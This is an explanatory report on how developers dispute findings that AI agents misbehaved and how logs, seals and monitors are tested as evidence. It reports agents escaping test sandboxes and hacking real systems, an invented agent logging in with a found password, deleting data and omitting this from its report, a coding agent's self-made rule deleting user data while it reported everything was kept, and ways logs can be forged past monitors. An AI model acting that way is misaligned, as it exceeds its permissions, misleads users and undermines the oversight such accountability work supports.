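# How AI developers dispute findings that a model misbehaved, and how the evidence is tested

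## What a finding of misbehaviour is, and on what grounds a developer can dispute it

A finding of misbehaviour is a stated conclusion that an AI model did something it should not have done, such as breaking into a computer or hiding an error from its user. Anyone can issue one, including a customer or a regulator. Nobody can fine or sue a model, so the developer, the company that trained it, has to answer the finding. EU law calls the developer the provider.

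These findings now rest largely on software-written records of what the model did, and another AI model often reads those records before any person does. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that testing nonprofits such as METR have told the US Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. So a dispute over a finding is usually about software output and how much an accuser may conclude from it.

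In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that by the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed containment failures, some of which reached live systems, including an Australian government health-statistics portal.

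### From the event to the decision

In an invented case, a wholesaler asks an agent to speed up a nightly stock report. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. This one traces the delay to a supplier's database, comes across a password for it in an old settings file, logs in, and deletes a table of expired orders. The report now runs in a minute. The agent's closing message to the wholesaler reads "Report optimised" and doesn't mention the login.

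A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that runs the agent. It carries out each command in the model's text, passes the result back to the model, and usually saves a record of the run, called the log. The transcript is the part of the log that shows the model's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results in order. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that the model writes before it acts or answers. In the wholesaler's log, the reasoning includes the line "there is a password here, try it".

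Overnight, a monitor checks the log. A monitor is an automated system, often itself a language model, that reads logs and flags suspected misbehaviour. It flags this log for "unauthorised access, possible concealment". A flag is a suspicion, and nobody has yet concluded that the model misbehaved. A monitor that checks thousands of logs will flag some that contain no misbehaviour.

In the morning the wholesaler's security analyst opens the transcript. She has to work out what happened, including whose database it was and whether anyone had permitted the login. She also has to decide whether the conduct came from the model, its instructions, its setup, its user or an intruder, a judgement called attribution. She blames the model and sends the material to a regulator, which issues a finding that the model broke into the supplier's database and deceived its user about it. Other people may decide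 the consequences. A court may award the supplier damages, the wholesaler may cancel its contract, and the developer may retrain the model.

The process that turns a model's run into a finding removes information and adds judgement. The log omits anything the harness did not record, and the flag reduces thousands of lines to four words. The most damaging word in the finding, "deceived", is a judgement that appears nowhere in the log.

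### Five grounds of dispute

The developer can contest the regulator's finding on any of these grounds:

1. The log is false or incomplete: the harness cut long outputs to save space, and the missing lines held the supplier's notice that customers may delete expired orders.
2. The monitor was wrong: it marked the login as unauthorised because nobody had given it the list of databases that the wholesaler's software may use.
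3. Something other than the model was responsible: an engineer at the wholesaler had written into the agent's instructions that it should use any password it found.
4. The description is too harsh: the wholesaler's instructions limited the closing message to two words, so the missing login shows brevity and not deceit.
5. The procedure was unfair: the regulator published its finding before it let the developer see the log.

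In late November 2026, Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking startup Keeper, accused Anthropic's model Claude of sabotaging his company's code. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), he had Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, audit the code, then published a timeline his engineer had compiled from Claude's work logs, office messages and the code's history. By his account, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude to keep every preference that members had stated about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, he says, Claude's helper agents had set aside ethnicity as a "protected trait" and added skin tone. Two days later, according to the timeline, an agent fixing the code deleted the skin-tone preferences, and in November Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference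 was included. Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

Anthropic disputed the word "sabotage". Edwin Arbus, of its communications team, responded to the complaints by writing that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work", and attributed the problem to "overcaution", a tendency to cling to rules that the model has made for itself during long tasks. He did not dispute that the preferences were deleted, only that this was sabotage, which implies a purpose that following a misguided rule does not. Kozloski had also charged that Claude acted "silently". One of the two people he had invited to check the logs, who writes as Crémieux, challenged this by pointing out that on 22 October Claude had written to the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences". Kozloski replied that no human at Keeper read every line,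 and that nobody had asked for the rule.

The audit is weaker evidence than the logs. Kozloski says he simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, so the prompt named both the suspect and the offence. Neon's verdict is hard to assess without knowing how often it reports sabotage in clean code under the same prompt. Claude's own statements are no stronger as evidence than the audit. One user pressed it about Keeper until it wrote "That was sabotage of that user, full stop". Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, objects in Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* that chatbots will accept blame and apologise even for a justified decision.

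Completeness also matters in this case because Kozloski published only four redacted exhibits and a summary that Neon wrote. Some readers took the words "unless you say yes" in the logs to mean that Claude had asked permission and the engineers had ignored the request. Kozloski says the line concerned a different question. An outsider would need the full transcript to determine which reading is right.

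A developer that blames the test setup for a model's misbehaviour may end up blaming itself, because the setup was often built by the developer or a firm working with it. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case uncovered by Irregular, a company that tests its models. The models had internet access by mistake during an evaluation, and they broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. A spokesperson said that the evaluation ran with "reduced safeguards, under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. This is a fair answer to anyone who fears that the product on sale will do the same, but it doesn't address objections to the testing.

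On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. OpenAI had called the attack evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state replies that talk of "rogue" AI is science fiction and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given models that OpenAI knew to be dangerous and a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". Both sides agree that the agents carried out the attack, but they dispute how far the company was responsible for it. Showing that its model was not at fault does little to help a developer in that dispute.

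Developers also revise their explanations of what caused a problem. Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame for a month-long decline in its coding tool's performance, then acknowledged in April 2026 that its own engineering missteps had caused it, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). That episode concerned poor performance, not misconduct, but it is a reason to treat a developer's first explanation as provisional.

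The way incidents are counted can make a description harsher, just as adjectives can. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When the attorney general's office announced the suit, it called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. "Cyber incidents" sounds more serious than a loss of control during testing, which may harm nobody outside the laboratory. The 80 are cases that OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK notes in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

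Objections to procedure have so far been mild. OpenAI's spokesperson said that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Selective treatment would not make the state's account of the attack any less true. In Europe, the more basic objection is that the authority may lack the power to act, because lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

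### Who issues findings, and who holds the evidence

Developers issue many findings against their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected, concerning or unauthorised behaviour and said that it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI made these findings about models it ran itself, and it keeps the records. Outsiders therefore have little to contest in what it admits and can only guess whether it left anything out.

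An evaluator is a person or body, inside or outside the developer, that tests a model or examines its conduct. An outside evaluator that runs its own tests has its own logs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 actions in which models tried to compromise real people and organisations during its tests in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers said that the 19 actions came from "a few connected behaviors" and that they were not yet sure when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. In a statement that Axios also carries, Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the institute "to learn more about this incident", which suggests it had not yet seen the whole record. An evaluator can also be a competing developer. Cohere said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing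 during a test, according to The Vanguard USA.

Affected companies and customers have whatever the model left on their machines. Keeper had work logs and code history. In a related complaint, a pixel artist who writes as Astropulse said that Claude had spoiled an image model he was training. Anthropic's Arbus disputed the comparison behind the claim and asked him for session IDs, which identify the runs in question. He replied that he was collecting a packet, Freedom Bunker reports.

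Regulators usually start with very little information and have to ask for more. California says its subpoenas brought in public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

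Courts come last and work from what the parties submit. As of early December 2026, there were no news reports of a court or regulator formally ruling on a disputed finding of this kind. California's case was still at the allegation stage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

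### Why it matters who holds the logs

If the invented incident had happened in the developer's own test laboratory instead of on the wholesaler's computers, the developer would have the whole log, the chain of thought and the harness, so it could raise any argument about the evidence. It could look for missing lines, run the monitor on logs that it knows contain no misbehaviour and count the false flags, or repeat the task with different instructions to see whether the model still uses the password.

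The difficulty is that outsiders have to take the results on trust. Anthropic faced this problem with the sabotage claims. Arbus denied them, but in the same post he confirmed that the company had run hidden safeguards against some AI research for the first two days after it launched its model Fable 5 in June. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent critic, replied by asking for third-party audits. A developer in this position can also find that a dispute about its model becomes one about its candour. This has happened to OpenAI in California, where the state's charges now include obstruction of the inquiry. Such a developer also can't easily claim that it never saw the evidence.

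When the accuser holds the logs, the developer may suspect that the harness dropped lines or that the monitor misfired, but it can't prove either. It can describe how its model generally behaves, which is roughly what Anthropic did when it spoke of overcaution, but it can't say what happened in the run. It therefore has to raise the procedural ground before the others. If the accuser is a public authority, the developer may have a right of access to the file, meaning the documents on which the case rests. Once it has seen them, it can begin to argue about the log, the monitor and the cause. If the accuser is a customer who posts excerpts on social media, the developer has no such right and can only ask for the logs.

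The evidence is often split between the developer and the party affected. If a model breaks into a company's servers, the company can see the commands that arrived but not the reasoning behind them. The developer may have that reasoning in its transcripts but not know what the commands did on the company's servers.

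## Logs: who writes them and how they can be checked

An agent's log contains a transcript of the model's text, its commands and their results, along with material that the harness adds, such as instructions to the model, timestamps and error notices. Some harnesses save the log as a plain chat history, and others save it as a database of events.

The harness writes the whole log to one file, but the content comes from several sources. In the wholesaler's case, the line "there is a password here, try it" came from the model, the request for a faster report came from the wholesaler, and the confirmation that a table was gone came from the supplier's database. Anyone who quotes the password line against the developer is relying on the harness's copy.

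The value of a log passage as evidence depends on who or what produced it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether outsiders can check an agent's log, gives the example of a tool output confirming that a test file was unchanged, after which the model wrote "All checks pass". The log is good evidence that the model made this claim, but showing that the claim was true would require the output of the checks themselves.

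Harnesses also sometimes record text under the wrong author. In one run, the researchers found a timeout notice from SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, stored as if the model had written it. When a finding of misbehavior rests on a quotation, the developer should therefore first confirm that the model wrote it.

### Gaps in a log that contains nothing false

SWE-agent accepts one command per reply. In one run, the model sent three commands at once, and SWE-agent rejected the reply with a message telling the model to send a single command, which the model then did. The saved log contains the single command and its result but omits the rejected reply and the rejection message, although the model had seen both. The entries before and after the omission read as continuous, so a reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

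Dai and colleagues came across commands missing from the logs when they ran SWE-agent exactly as released, with GPT-5.5 as the model, twice on each of 14 coding tasks. In 19 of the 28 runs, the log lacked at least one command that the model had sent. Across all the runs, 37 of 412 commands were missing. The model had sent 21 of them in batches, 14 included a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and the researchers could not explain the other two.

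A gap like this could hurt either side in a dispute. If the wholesaler's agent had tried something worse in a refused reply, the regulator would never learn of it. If the agent had instead asked whether it was allowed to use the password, the developer would lose its best evidence.

A log can also contain text that the model never received. Cline, another coding harness, sometimes cut a long tool output to 8,000 characters before passing it to the model but kept the full text in its log. A reader of that log could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored a warning, when the warning was in the text Cline had cut.

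The researchers compared 365 unaltered logs with a separate account of the same runs and found that only 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. They needed the separate account to identify those 33.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The usual protection for a log is a seal, a calculation that exposes later changes. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one letter gives a different fingerprint, and with a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

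In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function and h_i is the resulting fingerprint. The chain begins from a fixed value h_0.

Real fingerprints are too long to follow by hand, so the table below uses a toy function on five entries from the wholesaler's log. Each entry's fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the entry's code number and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

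| Entry | Content | Code | Fingerprint as written | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for a faster report | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Model opens an old settings file | 45 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | Model logs in to the supplier's database | 30, later 53 | 60 | 83 |
| 4 | Model deletes the expired orders | 8 | 40 | 7 |
| 5 | Model writes "Report optimised" | 21 | 10 | 70 |

Suppose someone later edits entry 3 to make it look like a login to the wholesaler's own database, which changes the entry's code from 30 to 53. The editor might be a person or an agent (agents altered records during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face). An examiner who recalculates the chain gets 7 × 32 + 53 = 277, which leaves a remainder of 83, but the log has 60 next to entry 3. If the editor also replaces the 60 with 83, the mismatch moves to entry 4, where the calculation now gives 7 and the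 log has 40.

Someone who alters the log can recalculate every fingerprint from entry 3 onwards, producing a forged chain that ends in 70 and passes every internal check. Only someone who noted earlier that the original chain ended in 10 can expose the forgery, so the latest fingerprint has to go to an outsider while the log is still being written. The outsider doesn't need to see the log, because a public timestamping service can sign and date a fingerprint without receiving any of the text behind it.

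An outsider's copy is also the only defence against someone deleting the end of a log. If someone deletes the last two of five entries, the first three still form a valid chain. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that replaying a hash chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Replaying it rules out truncation only if the examiner knows from another source where the chain should end.

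Checking one entry in a chain means recalculating the chain, which is slow for a long log and requires all the entries. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. It fingerprints every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint, the root, is left. To prove that entry 3 belongs to a log of eight, the log's holder supplies the entry and three fingerprints: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2, and one for entries 5 to 8. The examiner fingerprints entry 3, combines the result with the other three fingerprints, and compares the outcome with the root that the outsider holds. Doubling the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20, because 2^20 is just over a million.

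This is useful to a developer whose log covers thousands of customers, because it can prove to a regulator that one entry is genuine without revealing the rest of the log.

### What a seal can't show

A seal can show that nobody has changed a log since the harness wrote it, but not that the log was accurate in the first place. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness. In 14 runs they made aider leave out the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it add a passage the model had never written, saying that the model had rerun the tests and that "every test passes". The hash chain verified on all 28 logs because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

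The researchers also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found no log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks kept a log to which the software only adds entries, one of them with a checksum that the same software computes. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model read the code and cited a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. People rechecked only the one on which the models differed, and they sided with the first model. The survey did not cover frameworks without public source code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so it does not show what logs their makers keep internally.

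A sealed log can still be incomplete. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) describe a company that monitors public web addresses and seals what it reads. Its software stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 of the 3,413 addresses it monitored returned exactly that amount. The seals on those readings may be perfect, but each probably protects only the first part of a longer document. They therefore recommend that each record an auditor relies on include whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. The last item would have revealed the gap in SWE-agent's logs only if someone had known about the omission.

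### Whether a careful reader can spot a false log

An investigator who has no other account to compare with a log may hope that a false log will look wrong. Dai and colleagues tested whether false logs do look wrong, using logs from 140 runs in which a Claude Sonnet 5 agent attempted each of fourteen coding tasks twice in each of five harnesses. Eight tasks recreated faults from real software incidents, and six came from a standard set of coding problems.

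Three models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they read the logs, and in 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. The researchers then copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy, by removing an entry, rewriting one or adding one for an event that never happened. Each reader saw one log at a time and had to say whether someone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
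|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's rate was 85%, but it also often flagged clean logs. The gap between its two rates was 43.5 percentage points, the same as Claude's. Gemini flagged more logs of both kinds than Claude did, but there's little sign that it was better at telling them apart.

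The researchers fixed their log-altering script five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both side by side. Less careful edits would probably be easier to notice. DeepSeek still did slightly better than chance in the same comparison, mostly by spotting inserted entries.

Missing replies were the hardest to notice. When asked directly whether the aider logs described above were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more honest logs than incomplete ones. Claude rejected all 14 logs containing the invented test report. DeepSeek rejected 11 of them, but it also rejected 11 of the 14 honest logs, so it could not tell the two apart. But when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented passage as the agent's own report all 14 times.

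The models also overrated their evidence. The researchers asked them to quote the passages behind their answers and to label each as the agent's own words or as support for those words, such as tool output. Gemini labeled 96% of its quotations as support, but a mechanical check found that 41% were. The figures were 87% and 69% for Claude, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Between 4% (Claude) and 15% (DeepSeek) of the quotations did not appear in the material. When an accuser presents an audit written by a model, as Keeper did, the developer has good reason to find every quotation in the log and check who produced it.

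### Comparing the log with a second account

A party outside the harness can also keep its own log of the run. Dai and colleagues did this at two points that a harness can't avoid. One program sat between the harness and the model and copied every request and reply. Another recorded each process that started on the computer and each file that changed. The harness could not edit the ledger that both programs wrote to, which had a hash chain and a public timestamp.

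Software then compared the ledger with the harness's log. It classed ledger text missing from the log as an omission, and text found only in the log as an invention or a rewrite. The comparison needs a short set of rules for each log format, because a harness legitimately logs some text that it never sends to the model.

The strictest test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, and the researchers fixed all the rules before the first run. They altered copies of 66 logs, and the comparison caught 64 of the alterations. The check for invented entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, correctly, because SWE-agent had left commands out. When the researchers repeated the test on two more harnesses, the comparison caught 52 of 56 alterations and again reported no invented entries in the unaltered logs.

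Fixing the rules in advance made this result, no false flags in 84 logs, much more convincing than an earlier one. In the earlier test, on 115 clean logs from runs with DeepSeek's model, the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand left 37 false flags. They got this down to one only by adding exemptions after reading the logs. With 84 logs in the later test, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 3.5%.

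One of the two alterations that escaped detection changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the copy of the model's traffic doesn't contain it. Someone trying to make a run look successful would most want to change the last test result. The part of the ledger that covers the computer can help detect this because it records the exit code, the number a test program returns when it stops, which indicates success or failure.

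Exit codes also exposed a more elaborate deception, in which the researchers made a harness replace failing test results with passing ones before either the model or the log received them. The log and the model's traffic therefore matched, though both contained the false results. The exit codes identified all 11 altered runs and flagged none of the 14 unaltered ones. In two of the altered runs, the fault remained at the end. Claude judged both correctly from the log alone but got both wrong when it also had the ledger, which repeated the false result. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that giving an investigator more records does not replace comparing those records mechanically.

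The researchers also gave DeepSeek's model the rules and asked it to insert entries that the comparison would miss. It failed in all 65 attempts with new text and succeeded in all 35 in which it repeated a genuine sentence from the log. Such repetition can matter because a second copy of "login successful" makes one intrusion look like two. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also falsely flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

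The results are strong for coding tasks of at most seven minutes on computers that the researchers controlled, which is all the study covered. In the strictest test, the harness could reach the outside world only through the program that copied its traffic. An agent that works for days, browses the web and uses other companies' services would need many more recording points, and the study did not test one.

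### Who would keep the second account

The researchers ran the ledger themselves and assumed that whoever runs it is honest. In a real dispute, most of the obvious candidates for that job have an interest in the outcome. If the wholesaler keeps the ledger, the accuser controls both accounts. A cloud company could keep it on its own servers, but the largest ones also sell or invest in AI models. An auditing firm would be more independent, though less so if the developer is paying it.

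As a further check on their own honesty, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model supplier's own copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, which receive replies in a continuous stream, the supplier returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls, but those all matched too.

This works because the model's supplier had no stake in whether the harness's logs were accurate. When the complaint is against the developer, the stored copy is the developer's own record. It may well be accurate, but the developer could have altered it after learning of the complaint. If it matches the developer's log, that shows only that one company's files are consistent. The problem is worst in the developer's own laboratory, where the developer typically runs the model, the harness and any ledger.

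The developer's stored copy can still serve as evidence in two situations. In the first, it matches a ledger kept by the customer making the accusation. Both sides can then rely on it, since opponents in a dispute have no reason to invent the same transcript. Comparing the two records also protects the developer from a customer who has doctored a log. Anthropic asked the pixel artist Astropulse for session IDs, presumably to look up its own records of the runs. An independent ledger would let him check whatever Anthropic found. In the second situation, the developer sent fingerprints of its stored calls to an outsider as they happened, before anyone complained. After that, it could not change the stored calls unnoticed. It could still have stored something false at the start, but only before knowing which calls would matter.

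The main drawback of keeping a second record is the loss of privacy. A ledger of everything that passes between harness and model contains whatever the agent read, including the supplier's password in the wholesaler's case. For a hospital or a law firm, the ledger would be a second complete copy of its confidential files, held by someone else. The technical burden is small by comparison. In the 84 runs, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in the format the researchers used. Copying the traffic delayed each call by about a millisecond.

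One compromise is to give the outsider only fingerprints and leave the text with the customer. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar approach for companies that don't want to share raw logs, in which each company publishes signed references and fingerprints that auditors use to confirm that records match. This weakens the check, because if an entry disappears from the customer's files, the outsider can prove that something is missing but not what it was. Unless the software mixes in a random value before fingerprinting, anyone with the fingerprints may also be able to uncover short secrets such as passwords by fingerprinting likely guesses and looking for a match.

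An outside ledger also can't record reasoning that the developer keeps on its own servers, so settling a dispute about what the model intended could still depend on the developer's transcripts.

### Attested hardware

An outsider who holds fingerprints of a log can detect later changes, but not entries that were already false when the outsider received the fingerprints. Attested hardware is meant to reduce this problem. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, that the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor compares that fingerprint with the one for the published harness code. The chip's signature also covers the key the program uses to sign its log entries, so an entry with a valid signature must have come from that code.

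Ghanem and Al-Bander arrange evidence in four grades according to who could have tampered with it:

- Grade 0 is the agent's own account of what it did, which the agent can make up.
- Grade 1 is a log that the developer or another provider controls. The agent can't edit it unnoticed, but the provider or the operator of the machine can.
- Grade 2 adds signatures and a Merkle tree whose root an outsider holds. This exposes changes after the root has been lodged, but not entries invented before that.
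- Grade 3 requires entries produced inside an enclave, or a mathematical proof of the computation, so that the provider can't invent them either.

Even grade 3 fails if someone compromises the chip's own keys. A finding gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on, so a finding that depends on one unsigned provider log is grade 1, even if every other entry is attested. Most of what a developer could offer from its own servers today would be grade 1. The paper bases this ranking on reasoning. It uses an invented procurement agent as its example and calculates detection rates from assumed probabilities, but does not test a running system.

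Attestation also would not fix SWE-agent's problem. An unmodified copy running in an enclave would drop the same replies, and the entries it did write would all have valid signatures. The auditor would at least know which code had run and could look for the fault in it. An enclave around the harness proves what text arrived, but nothing about the model that sent it. To show which model produced the text, the developer would have to attest the model's computation too.

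### Records of the decisions around a model

A log of one run leaves out earlier events, such as a change to the agent's instructions the week before, and who made it. In January 2026 Ojewale and colleagues proposed an audit trail for this wider history, from the choice of training data to deployment and later incidents. Each entry records the time, the actor, the type of event and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. It also includes the fingerprints that link it into a hash chain. The same chain records people's decisions, such as a manager approving a release or waiving a safety check, with the reason and any conditions.

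Their main example is a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version was running that day, what instructions it had and who approved it, but this information is often scattered across emails and engineering tools. In the wholesaler's case, the trail would show that an engineer had added the instruction to use any password, and when. That would strongly support the developer's argument that something other than the model was responsible.

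The researchers built a small prototype that plugs into common training and serving software. In live use, it stores fingerprints of requests and replies, with an optional short preview. This reveals little about users, but the full text has to be kept elsewhere if anyone is to read it later. The researchers claim only that a trail shows what changed and in what order, not why.

Such a trail has the same weakness as a harness's log when used as evidence against the organisation that keeps it, because that organisation's software reports the events and its staff enter the approvals. If a manager invents a safety review on the day of release, the trail will contain a properly sealed record of it. The proposal allows for outside timestamps and signatures from several organisations, which would make it harder to backdate a review after an incident.

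### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it once it is in use. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

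These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly beforehand. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses that the Act lists, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

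Until then, a developer or customer facing a disputed finding can't assume the Act required anyone to keep the log. Even afterwards, many disputes will involve systems that the duties don't cover. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it is powerful, and speeding up a stock report isn't a listed use.

Where Article 12 applies, it doesn't require a hash chain, an outside timestamp or a second writer. A provider could comply with a log that its own harness writes and its own staff can edit. A log that satisfies the Act may still fail the separate tests courts apply before they accept a machine's record as authentic. Six months of retention is also short for a dispute that starts with a complaint, moves to a regulator and ends in court, so a party that expects to need a log should ask for it early.

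## Automated monitors: how they flag misbehaviour and how their errors are measured

Even a genuine and complete log has to be read before it can serve as evidence, and AI companies produce far more logs than people can read. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which would take one person about 900 years to read at one minute each, without breaks. Companies therefore use automated monitors to do the first reading, and whether a finding stands can depend on how often the monitor is wrong.

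A monitor's detection rate is the share of real misbehaviour it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent logs it flags. Statisticians call the detection rate "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for one minus the false-alarm rate.

### From log to flag

Whoever sets up a monitor chooses what it reads. In the wholesaler's case, the monitor read only the transcript, not the list of permitted databases. Some monitors read one request at a time, so they can miss an attack whose steps each look harmless. In November 2026 Anthropic launched a service that looks for suspicious patterns across a business customer's requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

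The monitor then applies an instruction that describes the conduct to look for. The same log can pass or fail depending on that instruction, as Anthropic found when it ran several of its monitors on logs from its own cybersecurity tests. In three incidents, the task description said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the model broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. In its account of 9 September 2026, Anthropic reports that filters built to stop people from hacking with Claude triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each log, probably because the opening instructions described a hacking exercise. A run in which the model did nothing wrong would presumably have triggered them too. Anthropic doesn't use these filters in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much.

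Another monitor checks each action that Claude takes in the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the monitor was instructed not to block.

Many monitors give each log a score and flag any that score above a threshold. If the wholesaler's log scored 74 out of 100, the analyst would open the transcript with a threshold of 70 but not with a threshold of 80. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more innocent logs. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because a monitor could detect all misbehaviour by flagging every log. Monitors that answer only yes or no have no visible threshold,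 but rewording their instructions can have the same effect as changing one.

Error rates can also be measured per action or per log, and the difference is large for agents because their logs can contain many actions. The Mythos 5 log, for example, contained almost 1,900. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent actions, and flags a log if it flags any action in it. If the errors are independent, a log of 2,000 innocent actions has an 86% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86).

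A human reviews the flag next, but may not see the evidence straight away. Anthropic's service for business customers sends the customer's security staff a case file without the prompts or responses. Help Net Security reports that the conversations stay in the customer's own storage, where Anthropic's staff can't read them. If a customer accused Anthropic's model of misbehaving based on a flag, Anthropic would need the customer's help to check the conversations that were flagged, even though it built the monitor.

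Human review often ends with no finding. Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons content were off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the roughly 133 million affected exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models' limits. Staff read the 62, plus a sample of 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly malicious use. The search was for misuse by people, but findings against models raise the same difficulty, because a monitor can correctly identify a text as being about something dangerous and still be unable to detect that the author had permission.

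### Judging a whole log or applying formal rules

The simplest monitor gives a language model the whole log and asks whether anything in it breaks the policy. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) propose a method called Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance (TRAC). A language model labels the events in the log, for example as "login" or "payment", and a conventional program checks the labels against formal rules.

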